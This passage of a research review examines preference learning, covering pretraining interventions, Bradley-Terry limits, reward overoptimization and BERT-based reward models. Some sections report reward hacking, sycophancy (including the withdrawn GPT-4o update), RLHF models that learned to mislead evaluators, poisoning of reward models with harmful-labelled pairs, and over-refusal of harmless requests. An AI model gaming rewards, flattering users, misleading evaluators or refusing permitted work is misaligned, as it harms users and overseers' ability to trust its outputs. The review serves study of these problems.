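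*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used Maini's methods but varied when they were introduced. With ordinary sampling, models were safest when the rewritten text and refusals were added after 20% or 60% of pretraining, following a period of safe text only. With the tag-guided search, starting from the beginning worked best. The case for building in values early therefore rests mainly on Minder and colleagues' dilemmas, while resistance to harmful requests seems to depend less on an early start.

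### Costs, fixed values and lost knowledge

Korbak and colleagues consider the computation added by scoring a corpus small, because the scorer can be much smaller than the model in training. In their own experiment, however, the scorer, Detoxify, was the same size as the model. By a common rule of thumb, computing a network's outputs takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text, so scoring would have added roughly a third to the total. For a model 100 times larger, the same scorer would add about 0.3%. Korbak and colleagues also report that Google's PaLM 2 achieved good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its corpus. Rewriting takes more computation than scoring, because a model has to generate the new text. Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to produce 100 billion tokens.

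A more serious objection is that pretraining is a bad place for values that might change. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. A developer who built in a disputed value would have to repeat much of that work or try to train the value out, a problem early training was supposed to avoid. Adding the text late would reduce the amount of work to repeat. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the approach to a disputed value, compassion for animals, using only pro-animal text. Most of the crowd workers in the study of BERT's moral direction approved of eating meat. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the same methods could instil the values of bad actors, but point out that this is equally true of fine-tuning.

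Removing bad text also removes knowledge. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on the safest text answered more harmful requests than the one trained on raw text. They attribute this to the model never having been trained on unsafe patterns. Sam and colleagues likewise found that training on safe text alone gave the least safe model before fine-tuning. But when Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, harmful choices fell from 45% to 31%. The tests may explain the difference, since recognising a harmful request takes more knowledge of harm than choosing between two described actions. Developers still filter their data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining. Conditional training avoids most of the loss of knowledge because it keeps the bad text and labels it.

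A model can also become too cautious. Minder and colleagues found that the finished model from the *Safety Pretraining* project refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When they applied their own fine-tuning to the project's pretrained model, it refused 17.3% but was easier to attack. Much of the excess caution therefore came from the project's fine-tuning rather than its pretraining text.

### Masked models

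All these experiments trained generators. Korbak excludes encoders such as BERT in a footnote, as less popular and less relevant to his subject, so his results don't show how the five objectives would affect a masked model.

Most of these methods would carry over easily to BERT. A developer could filter its corpus, weight sentences by reward, or put a marker before each sentence to show whether a scorer approved of it, and then hide tokens as usual. BERT doesn't write text that a marker could steer, but it could learn to score text if the training program sometimes hid the marker. It would then have to predict from the surrounding words whether the scorer had approved of the sentence, and the probability it gave to the "good" marker could be used to rank texts. These rankings would copy the scorer's judgements, including its mistakes, so a developer who already had a scorer such as Detoxify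 would gain little from them.

Any further gain would have to come from better vectors, and the evidence for that is mixed. Sam and colleagues found that when the changes to pretraining started earlier, a linear classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using a generator's final-layer vectors. On GLUE, however, the small conditional models scored within a point of the ordinary ones, so the markers made little difference to how useful the vectors were in general.

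## The case that comparisons record approval rather than value

Training on comparisons, drawing out what a model already knows, and building preferences into pretraining all aim to match people's judgements of text, or a program's imitation of those judgements. Some researchers distrust this target, arguing that a comparison records what a rater approved of at one moment, which can differ from what is good.

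Suppose the customer with the worn shoes gets a new reply: "Of course! You'll have a full refund by Friday." A rater with only a minute to decide may prefer it to the offer of a repair, and the dataset contains only that choice. The same rater would choose the repair after learning that the shop never refunds worn shoes. Even that informed choice may not be good for the people affected. If the shoes fell apart because of a fault, the law may entitle the customer to a refund, and a rater who knows only the shop's policy would favour a reply that costs the customer money.

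*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the kinds of preference that such a choice might express. Elicited preferences are the answers people give when asked, welfare preferences concern a person's own life, and all-things-considered preferences take in morality and other people. In the paper's example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy but poor evidence of whether anyone should offer such a model, because nobody asked the copyright holders.

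### Why a preference may not be a value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call approaches "preferentist" if they equate human values with preferences and aim to satisfy those preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

One objection is that a preference carries too little information, because it ranks one text above another without giving a reason. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a polite offer of repair to "No refunds on worn shoes." Ana chooses it because it is helpful and Ben because it is polite, but their choices are recorded identically. If they then compare a curt offer of repair with a polite refusal, Ana will pick the offer and Ben the refusal, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier records. Philosophers call concepts such as "helpful" and "honest" thick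 because they describe as well as evaluate, and call "better" thin because it only evaluates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from thick concepts, so a model that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new cases as people would.

People also can't always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If the options were tied, a small bonus would break the tie, but an extra week's pay in the new country would probably not settle this choice. A rater who has to pick one of two texts in such a case still records a choice, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats it like any other.

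Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. A chatbot could gain approval by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a developer who counts only satisfied preferences can't tell which happened.

The best reply to all this appears partly in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own paper. Developers usually ask raters which text is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they personally want, so the answers are evidence about those standards. On this view, a comparison measures value without being identical to it, just as a thermometer reading measures temperature. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept a single learned score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or checking maths homework, where people readily weigh one consideration against another. They object to using one for a general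 assistant that advises a person for years.

A related reply is to aim at informed preferences, meaning what people would choose if they knew more or thought longer. This handles the example of the false promise of a refund. It helps less when people's values change, because there may be no better-informed answer to find. The thermometer reply is still a good one, and it makes much of the dispute empirical. Developers need to know how well a rater's choice measures the standard, and whether it still does once a model trains on it.

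### One score for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model gives each text one score for everybody. Three raters are enough to break it. Suppose they rank three replies to the customer like this:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Curt refusal | Polite refusal | Offer of repair |
| Ben | Polite refusal | Offer of repair | Curt refusal |
| Carla | Offer of repair | Curt refusal | Polite refusal |

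Each person's preferences are consistent, but two out of three people prefer the curt refusal to the polite one, two out of three prefer the polite refusal to the offer, and two out of three prefer the offer to the curt refusal. The model predicts a probability of 2/3 only when the preferred reply scores log 2, or about 0.69, above the other. The curt refusal must therefore score 0.69 above the polite one, which must score 0.69 above the offer, which must score 0.69 above the curt refusal. No set of scores can satisfy all three conditions, because each reply would have to score 2.08 more than itself.

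The model can do no better than give all three replies the same score. Its loss is then 0.69 per comparison, the same as guessing, whereas a model free to predict 2/3 each time would reach 0.64. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling many people's comparisons amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, each reply here gets three points.

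*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a list of numbers for each text. Its formula combines two texts' lists into a preference between them, and these preferences can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates replies on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by using a different quality to decide each comparison. A 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63% of the choices correctly, and their model predicted 100%. No ranking of three texts can agree with more than two of the three choices in a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model was mostly close to its ceiling of 67%.

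It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary data, because the researchers constructed the cycles. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, using the list of numbers raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers also trained generators with both kinds of reward model. After three rounds, GPT-4-turbo preferred the generators trained with the new kind, but their replies were longer, and they did worse in every setting once the score was corrected for length.

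A group can also disagree without producing cycles. If people split evenly between two replies, the replies get equal scores whether everyone is indifferent or two camps hold strong, opposing views. A majority can also outvote the people a text would hurt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice some forms of discrimination, a model trained on their answers will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing raters from the groups most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm.

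### Copying the annotator

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson et al., 2023) interprets a well-trained reward model as an estimate of the annotator's own probability distribution over texts. It assumes that the annotator has such a distribution, *p**, and chooses between two texts in proportion to their probabilities. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with *p** in place of exp(*r*). The paper proves that the training loss is lowest when exp *r*(*y*) is proportional to *p**(*y*). Preference learning therefore moves a model towards the distribution of its annotators, just as pretraining moves it towards the distribution of its corpus. If the annotators think Sydney is the capital of Australia, preference learning will teach the model that mistake.

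This holds only if the annotator chooses as the formula assumes. Long texts have low probabilities, so the formula gives short ones higher scores. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator based on a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the formula, this annotator preferred a sentence of at most 20 tokens to one of at least 30 about 97% of the time, although its own model would hardly ever generate such a short sentence. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the figure fell to 5%. Real raters tend to slightly prefer longer replies, so the unadjusted formula describes them badly.

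A worse failure comes from treating several annotators as one. In Dumoulin and colleagues' example, one person likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who made which choice. Some invented probabilities show what can happen:

| Coffee | First person's *p** | Second person's *p** | Average of the two | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iced | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.27 |
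| Lukewarm | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Hot | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.355 | 0.27 |

The first person picks iced over lukewarm 71% of the time, but the second does so only 3% of the time. Together, they pick lukewarm over iced 63% of the time, and over hot equally often. A single score per drink fits these figures exactly and ranks lukewarm first. That might be a fair compromise for a café that could serve only one kind of coffee, but it is a mistake for a chatbot, which can give different people different replies.

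Dumoulin and colleagues got the same result with text when they mixed choices from two simulated annotators, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The generator they trained on the mixture wrote medium-length sentences much more often than the model behind either annotator did. When all the choices came from one annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the generator learned to write both. The researchers could separate the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, but the same method failed on the sentences. Recording an anonymous annotator identifier with each comparison would remove the need to infer who made it.

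### How far a learned score can be pushed

A reward model also makes mistakes of its own, even when it learns from a perfectly consistent annotator. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a generator is trained against a reward model with such mistakes. Using human annotators would have required a huge number of judgements, so they replaced them with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them.

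They then had a generator with 1.2 billion parameters pursue a small model's score, either by best-of-*n* selection or by reinforcement learning. At first the gold score rose as well. Past a certain point it fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the one they started from. The gold score followed these curves:

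best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β (unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty) sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. For best-of-*n* the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the curve gives a score for any number of samples. The table uses invented values and sets α to 1 throughout.

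| Samples (*n*) | *d* | Gold score if β = 0.25 | Gold score if β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted results they had not yet seen, for up to 60,000 samples.

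Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was the same for all sizes and only β changed, so a larger reward model mainly delayed the downturn and raised the peak. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters performed almost at chance, and the researchers left them out. The generator's size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked after nearly the same amount of change.

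Random error alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing for it would always raise the gold score, but by less than the learned score rose. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much. The errors must therefore have some other pattern, such as being larger on text unlike the text people compared.

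At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty gave no more protection than stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

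Defenders of comparisons reply that developers can collect fresh data. Gao and colleagues' 2022 results partly support them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times made no difference. However, these results concern more data of the same kind, not new comparisons of the generator's latest writing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of the amount of data.

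Another proposal is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. That should remove errors that the models don't share. But Christian and colleagues found in 2026 that reward models inherit leanings from pretraining, so several models built from Llama could agree on a score for reasons unrelated to the raters. Mixing model families looks safer, though their study didn't test it.

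Since the gold model stood in for people, the experiment shows how a learned score diverges from its labeller's judgments. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similar decline with human judges. The gold-model experiment can't show whether the labeller's judgments were right, which matters because a score that perfectly copied a rater who can be flattered would still reward flattery.

### Raters who like to hear that they are right

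Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, looked for its source in human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. The researchers labelled features of each reply, such as whether it was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used a statistical model to find which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Other things being equal, the reward model they examined also scored truthful replies higher, so the raters' choices had not simply trained it to reward flattery.

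However, agreeing with someone is often the correct response, so counting agreeable replies doesn't distinguish courtesy from error. At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by judging the user's claim as well as the reply. They used a language model to grade three sets of human comparisons, including the Anthropic data (HH-RLHF). On test examples, the grader matched human labels about 92% of the time. The last column of the table gives the lead of agreeable replies, in percentage points, when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

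| Dataset and raters | More agreeable reply won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable reply won | Lead on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowd workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have only a weak general preference for agreement, and that much of it occurs where agreement is right. This is the best recent evidence for the counterargument that developers should choose and instruct raters better. The evidence is indirect because the datasets also differ in their questions and available replies, so the instructions may not have caused the difference.

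A weak preference for agreeable replies can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.35. If two replies were equally probable before training and differed only in agreeableness, the optimal generator under a KL penalty of strength 0.1 would make the more agreeable one about 35 times as probable as the other.

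On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users rated single replies instead of comparing them, but the ratings still measured approval, as did the trial that should have caught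 the fault.

Written principles might seem to remove the need for raters. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of principles, then trains on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour methods of this kind because the standard is explicit. They propose that the people affected negotiate what a good assistant should do, so that nobody has to infer it from thousands of choices.

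The 2026 evidence on this reply is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote values such as empathy and supportiveness into the marking instructions for a language-model judge, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama to score well with that judge. The model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised a value than when they played it down. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to cause trouble. When values were picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. Still, the result shows that a well-meant principle can introduce sycophancy without a human rater. Sycophancy can also arise after training. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

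### Raters who can't see the mistake

Even a rater who is not swayed by flattery would miss some errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, examined this problem in question answering and programming, where the researchers could check the answers. They concluded that ordinary RLHF had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a milder version in summarisers that raters liked because they copied whole sentences.

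Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, training did not improve the explanations, so evaluators found them unconvincing and often marked themselves unsure.

Raters can therefore approve of wrong answers and reject correct ones, and instructing them to reward only correct answers won't help if they can't tell which ones are correct. Where a test of correctness exists, the developer can train on its result directly. Advice, stories and summaries of long posts usually have no such test, so the most a developer can do is give raters more time, better tools or relevant expertise.

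### What a thousand bad comparisons can do

If raters make mistakes on one subject, the harm may spread to others. "Emergent misalignment" is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow subject on which a model learned it. Researchers first reported it in 2025 in language models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested for it in reward models.

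Puri and Prakash started with two strong reward models of about 8 billion parameters, one built from Llama and one from Qwen, whose developers had trained them on 26 million curated comparisons. For each experiment, they had a language model write 1,000 requests for medical or financial advice, each with a sound reply and a plausible but harmful one. One request concerns a two-year-old who has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound reply tells the parents to have her seen that day, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to hurry. Puri and Prakash labelled the harmful reply as the better one in every pair and fine-tuned the reward models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

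They also fine-tuned the reward models' base language models on the same pairs. They trained one version on only the harmful replies, using next-token prediction, and another on both replies, using DPO. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful reply in 799 new pairs on eight subjects, including law, careers and relationships.

| Starting network and training subject | Language model before | After next-token training | After DPO | Reward model |
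|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 95.5% |
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

The Llama reward model had favoured none of the harmful replies before this training. (Elsewhere the paper gives 97.6% instead of 95.5% for its financial version.) Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The comparison is loose because they measure a reward model's preference by its score and a language model's by the average log probability per token. A language model may also give a harmful reply a higher probability than a sound one yet seldom write anything like it. None of the DPO models' 800 replies to eight open-ended questions counted as misaligned, compared with 1.2% to 8% of replies from the models trained on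 the harmful replies alone.

Much of the change came from fine-tuning on a narrow subject, regardless of its content. The researchers trained a control on 1,000 pairs of sound medical replies, with the politer reply in each pair labelled as better. In both the control and the harmful versions, the angle between the network's vectors for sound and harmful advice shrank, from about 28 degrees to about 4 in the Llama model. Only the harmful labels then turned the vectors another degree or so, enough to put harmful advice ahead. The control ranked the harmful reply higher in 9.5% of the new pairs.

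A developer who downloaded one of these reward models might not notice a problem. On RewardBench 2, the harmful Llama versions lost only about 5 points overall and still beat the untouched Qwen model. Their accuracy on the safety questions fell by 7 to 11 points but stayed above 85%, so they had learned to give higher scores to a certain kind of bad advice rather than to harm in general.

Puri and Prakash didn't train a generator against the altered reward models, so the harm to a chatbot remains an inference. They ran most versions only once, and language models wrote all the text. They also reversed every label, whereas raters who have a minute for each pair get only some wrong. The experiment doesn't show how many wrong labels are needed to produce the same result.

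## How well pretrained models rank texts before and after they see comparisons

Supporters of elicitation and supporters of training on comparisons disagree first about how well a pretrained network can rank texts before it learns from human judgements. If BERT has already learned what people like from pretraining, and that knowledge is easy to read out, a simple calculation on its vectors should rank good texts above bad ones, and comparisons would improve the ranking only slightly.

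### News summaries and a frozen BERT

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured how well pretrained models ranked summaries before and after training on comparisons. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with one summary of each article by a person and four by computer programs. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of each summary from −1 to 1.

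The researchers first tested scores that involved no training on these ratings. BERT-large turned each summary and the human-written summary of the same article into vectors, and the score was the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when they point in the same direction. This score had a rank correlation of 0.312 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The simplest version of ROUGE, which counts the words the two summaries share, reached 0.290.

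They then trained a reward model that takes an article and a summary and needs no human-written reference summary. BERT-large turned each text into a vector, and a small network with one hidden layer turned the two vectors into a score. Training adjusted only the small network's roughly two million weights and left BERT's parameters frozen. Five summaries of an article make ten pairs, and the summary with the higher average rating in each pair counted as preferred. Training on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss raised the rank correlation on articles outside the training set to 0.505.

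The table sets these results beside those for vectors that didn't come from BERT.

| Source of the vectors | No training on judgements | Trained on preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older encoders | 0.329 | 0.318 to 0.354 |
| BERT-large | 0.312 | 0.505 |

BERT and the training on pairs each achieved little alone but did much better together. If the scores and ratings followed normal distributions, a model with a correlation of 0.312 would put two random summaries in the right order about 61% of the time. The trained model, at 0.505, would do so about 68% of the time, which still leaves many pairs in the wrong order.

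Both sides can cite this result as support. BERT stayed frozen, so its vectors must already have held the information that separated good summaries from bad ones, as supporters of elicitation would expect. But recovering that information took training on a few thousand pairs, because cosine similarity alone didn't do it.

The table does not isolate the effects of pretraining and training on comparisons, because other things changed too. The untrained scores compare a summary with a human-written one, whereas the trained models compare it with the article. The older encoders in the right-hand column also used pretrained word vectors, so the rows differ in how much pretraining they involve, not whether they involve any. Those encoders also had smaller networks, with 100 hidden units compared with BERT's 1,024.

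The experiment is also weak evidence about the effect of comparisons, because the researchers made the pairs from ratings. When they trained the same BERT model to predict the ratings directly, it reached 0.487, only 0.018 lower than with pairs. The design of the trained part mattered more. In another reward model, which scored a summary by the cosine similarity between its sentence vectors and the article's, BERT's vectors reached only 0.325, while an older encoder's reached 0.396.

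A score that ranks finished summaries well may still be a poor guide for writing new ones, so Böhm and colleagues also used their learned score for reinforcement learning. In the clearest comparison, they trained a summariser once with ROUGE as the reward and once with the learned score. This summariser picks sentences from an article and rephrases them.

| Reward in training | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating (1 to 3) | Share of articles where it got the higher rating |
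|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned score | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

People preferred the summaries with the lower ROUGE score, but only three people rated them, on only 20 articles. In another test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles, made of whole sentences taken from the articles. Summaries from a system trained on the learned score had an average rating of 2.52, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems, although its ROUGE scores were lower than those of most other recent systems. This comparison is less informative about the learned score because the systems also differed in other ways. For example, the system trained on the learned score received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

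The rephrased summaries still contained false statements. In one article, the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time after Floyd Mayweather was late for a workout, but the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The reward trained only the part of the system that picks sentences, so it could do little to prevent mistakes in rephrasing.

### Which situation is more pleasant?

In a different kind of test, people ranked the texts directly. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing what language models have learned about morality. One of its five tasks concerns utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it.

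Crowd workers wrote pairs of short situations and ranked them. In one pair, a mother insists that the narrator text her during a first date in one situation and insists on coming along in the other. Other workers then ranked the same situations, and the researchers discarded pairs on which people substantially disagreed. About 23,000 pairs remained.

The researchers fine-tuned several encoders to score each situation, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the ranked pairs. The table shows how often each model put a new pair in the right order. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

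| Model | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of pretrained word vectors | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-base | 73.4% | 44.9% |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3, shown a few examples | 73.7% | 64.8% |

The researchers filtered the pairs in the hard test to remove superficial cues, which is probably why some models did worse than chance on it. The word-vector model ignores word order, yet it came within six points of BERT-base on the ordinary test. Much of BERT-base's success there may therefore come from words that nearly always signal a bad situation, such as "cancer".

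More pretraining made the comparisons more useful. RoBERTa-large is about the size of BERT-large but was pretrained on roughly ten times as much text. After training on the same comparisons, it scored 4.9 points higher than BERT-large on the ordinary test and 13.8 points higher on the hard one.

Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores for the encoders before fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much the comparisons improved the rankings. The moral direction in BERT's vectors suggests that the encoders may already have had some ability to rank the texts, but that direction measures how acceptable something is, not how pleasant, and it was tested on different texts.

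A model can also rank most pairs correctly and still give some outcomes strange scores. RoBERTa-large gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2, winning $101,000 a utility of 14.9, and winning $101,101 a utility of only 11.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 3.7 between the first and last scores implies that about 98% of people would rather win $100,000 than $101,101. RoBERTa-large also scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7, and it gave the death of everyone on Earth a higher utility than a severe car accident. A developer who used these scores as a reward could train another system to pursue outcomes that RoBERTa-large scored too highly.

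LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is, and that researchers should instead state which values they are testing and whose values those are. The utility task partly answers this objection, because the researchers asked workers to rank situations as a typical person from the United States would. Its accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with one group's judgements, on questions where that group mostly agrees.

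The encoders' uncertainty was also a poor guide to where people disagree. Another ETHICS test, about whether an action was wrong, used that uncertainty to separate disputed cases from clear ones. BERT-large scored 58% and RoBERTa-large 69%, where guessing would score 50%.

### Translation, where the untrained score is already good

Translation allows a fairer comparison of untrained and trained methods than summarisation does in one respect, because both kinds of method compare a text with a human-written reference. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced the untrained method, which uses BERT's vector for every token. It matches each token in the machine's translation to the reference token whose vector is most similar, and the average similarity is called precision. Matching from the reference to the translation gives recall, and the usual score combines the two.

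*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) fine-tuned BERT to predict how people rate a translation, given the translation and a reference. Unlike a reward model, BLEURT learns from ratings, and its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating. The table compares the methods on translations into English from two annual competitions. Each figure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

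| Method | Trained on human ratings? | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | 0.324 | 0.228 |
| BERTScore with BERT | No | 0.533 | 0.310 |
| BERTScore with RoBERTa | No | 0.580 | 0.329 |
| BERT-large fine-tuned on ratings | Yes | 0.598 | 0.345 |
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.625 | 0.356 |

On the 2017 data, BERTScore with BERT ordered about 77% of pairs correctly, and BERT-large fine-tuned on 5,360 ratings ordered about 80% correctly. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa in BERTScore gave most of the same improvement without any ratings. Every method did worse on the 2018 data, partly because the human ratings that year were noisier.

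Human judgements therefore added less here than in the summarisation experiment. A likely reason is that a reference translation determines most of what a good translation should contain, so similarity to it is a good proxy for quality. An article can have many good summaries, and some may be quite unlike the reference.

Even with the untrained method, a developer has to decide which quality of a text matters more before choosing a formula. *BERTScore* reports that, in a test on shortened texts, recall correlated at 0.64 with ratings of how well a text kept its meaning, but only at 0.29 with ratings of its grammar. For precision, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.47.

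The last row of the table includes an extra stage of training that used no human ratings. Sellam and colleagues made 6.5 million altered versions of sentences from Wikipedia by having BERT fill in blanks, translating sentences into another language and back, and dropping words. Before training BERT on any ratings, they trained it to compare each original sentence with its altered version and predict several automatic scores, including BLEU and BERTScore, and whether one sentence followed from the other. On the 2017 data, this stage raised the result for BERT-base from 0.568 to 0.610, higher than the result for BERT-large without it.

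*MISMATCH* (2023) used about 160,000 artificial examples and trained its model to recognise types of error rather than predict automatic scores. It reports higher correlations than BLEURT for every language pair in the 2018 and 2019 competitions. Extra training on suitable examples can partly replace human judgements, though both methods still finish with human ratings or depend on human-written references.

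### Learning from the rejected text

None of these experiments shows whether training requires the worse text in each pair. A developer could instead keep only the better texts and continue ordinary next-token training on them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared this approach with training on pairs at Anthropic. It used generators with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, including two at BERT scale, with 197 million and 810 million.

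The first approach, imitation learning, trains the model to minimise the next-token loss on the better text alone. The model then ranks two new texts by their average log probability per token. The second approach trains the model to output a score, using the Bradley-Terry loss on both texts.

The score did much better than imitation on tasks that involved degrees of quality, and its lead tended to grow with the size of the model. These tasks included ranking the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues' raters had compared, ranking the situations in the ETHICS utility task, and choosing the most sensible continuation of a description in the HellaSwag test. The two approaches performed about equally well when an answer was simply right or wrong, such as whether a Python function passed its tests, which word ended a passage, or whether an action was morally acceptable.

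Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples available for imitation. When quality varies by degree, a developer must either keep only the very best texts, which leaves few examples, or also train the model to imitate mediocre ones. A model trained to score texts can learn from a mediocre text by ranking it below a better one and above a worse one.

That explanation is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways too. The code models had already trained on a lot of Python, and predicting the last word of a passage is almost the same as pretraining, so imitation started out strong on both tasks. Language models wrote all of HellaSwag's wrong answers, which may have favoured the score, since a network could do well by learning to recognise machine-written text without judging which continuation made sense.

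The summaries provide the best evidence for comparisons, because people made the choices and neither text was simply correct. The researchers trained on 64,000 pairs and tested on 29,000 others, and the score was far more accurate than imitation. Rafailov and colleagues later got a consistent result when fine-tuning on preferred summaries alone.

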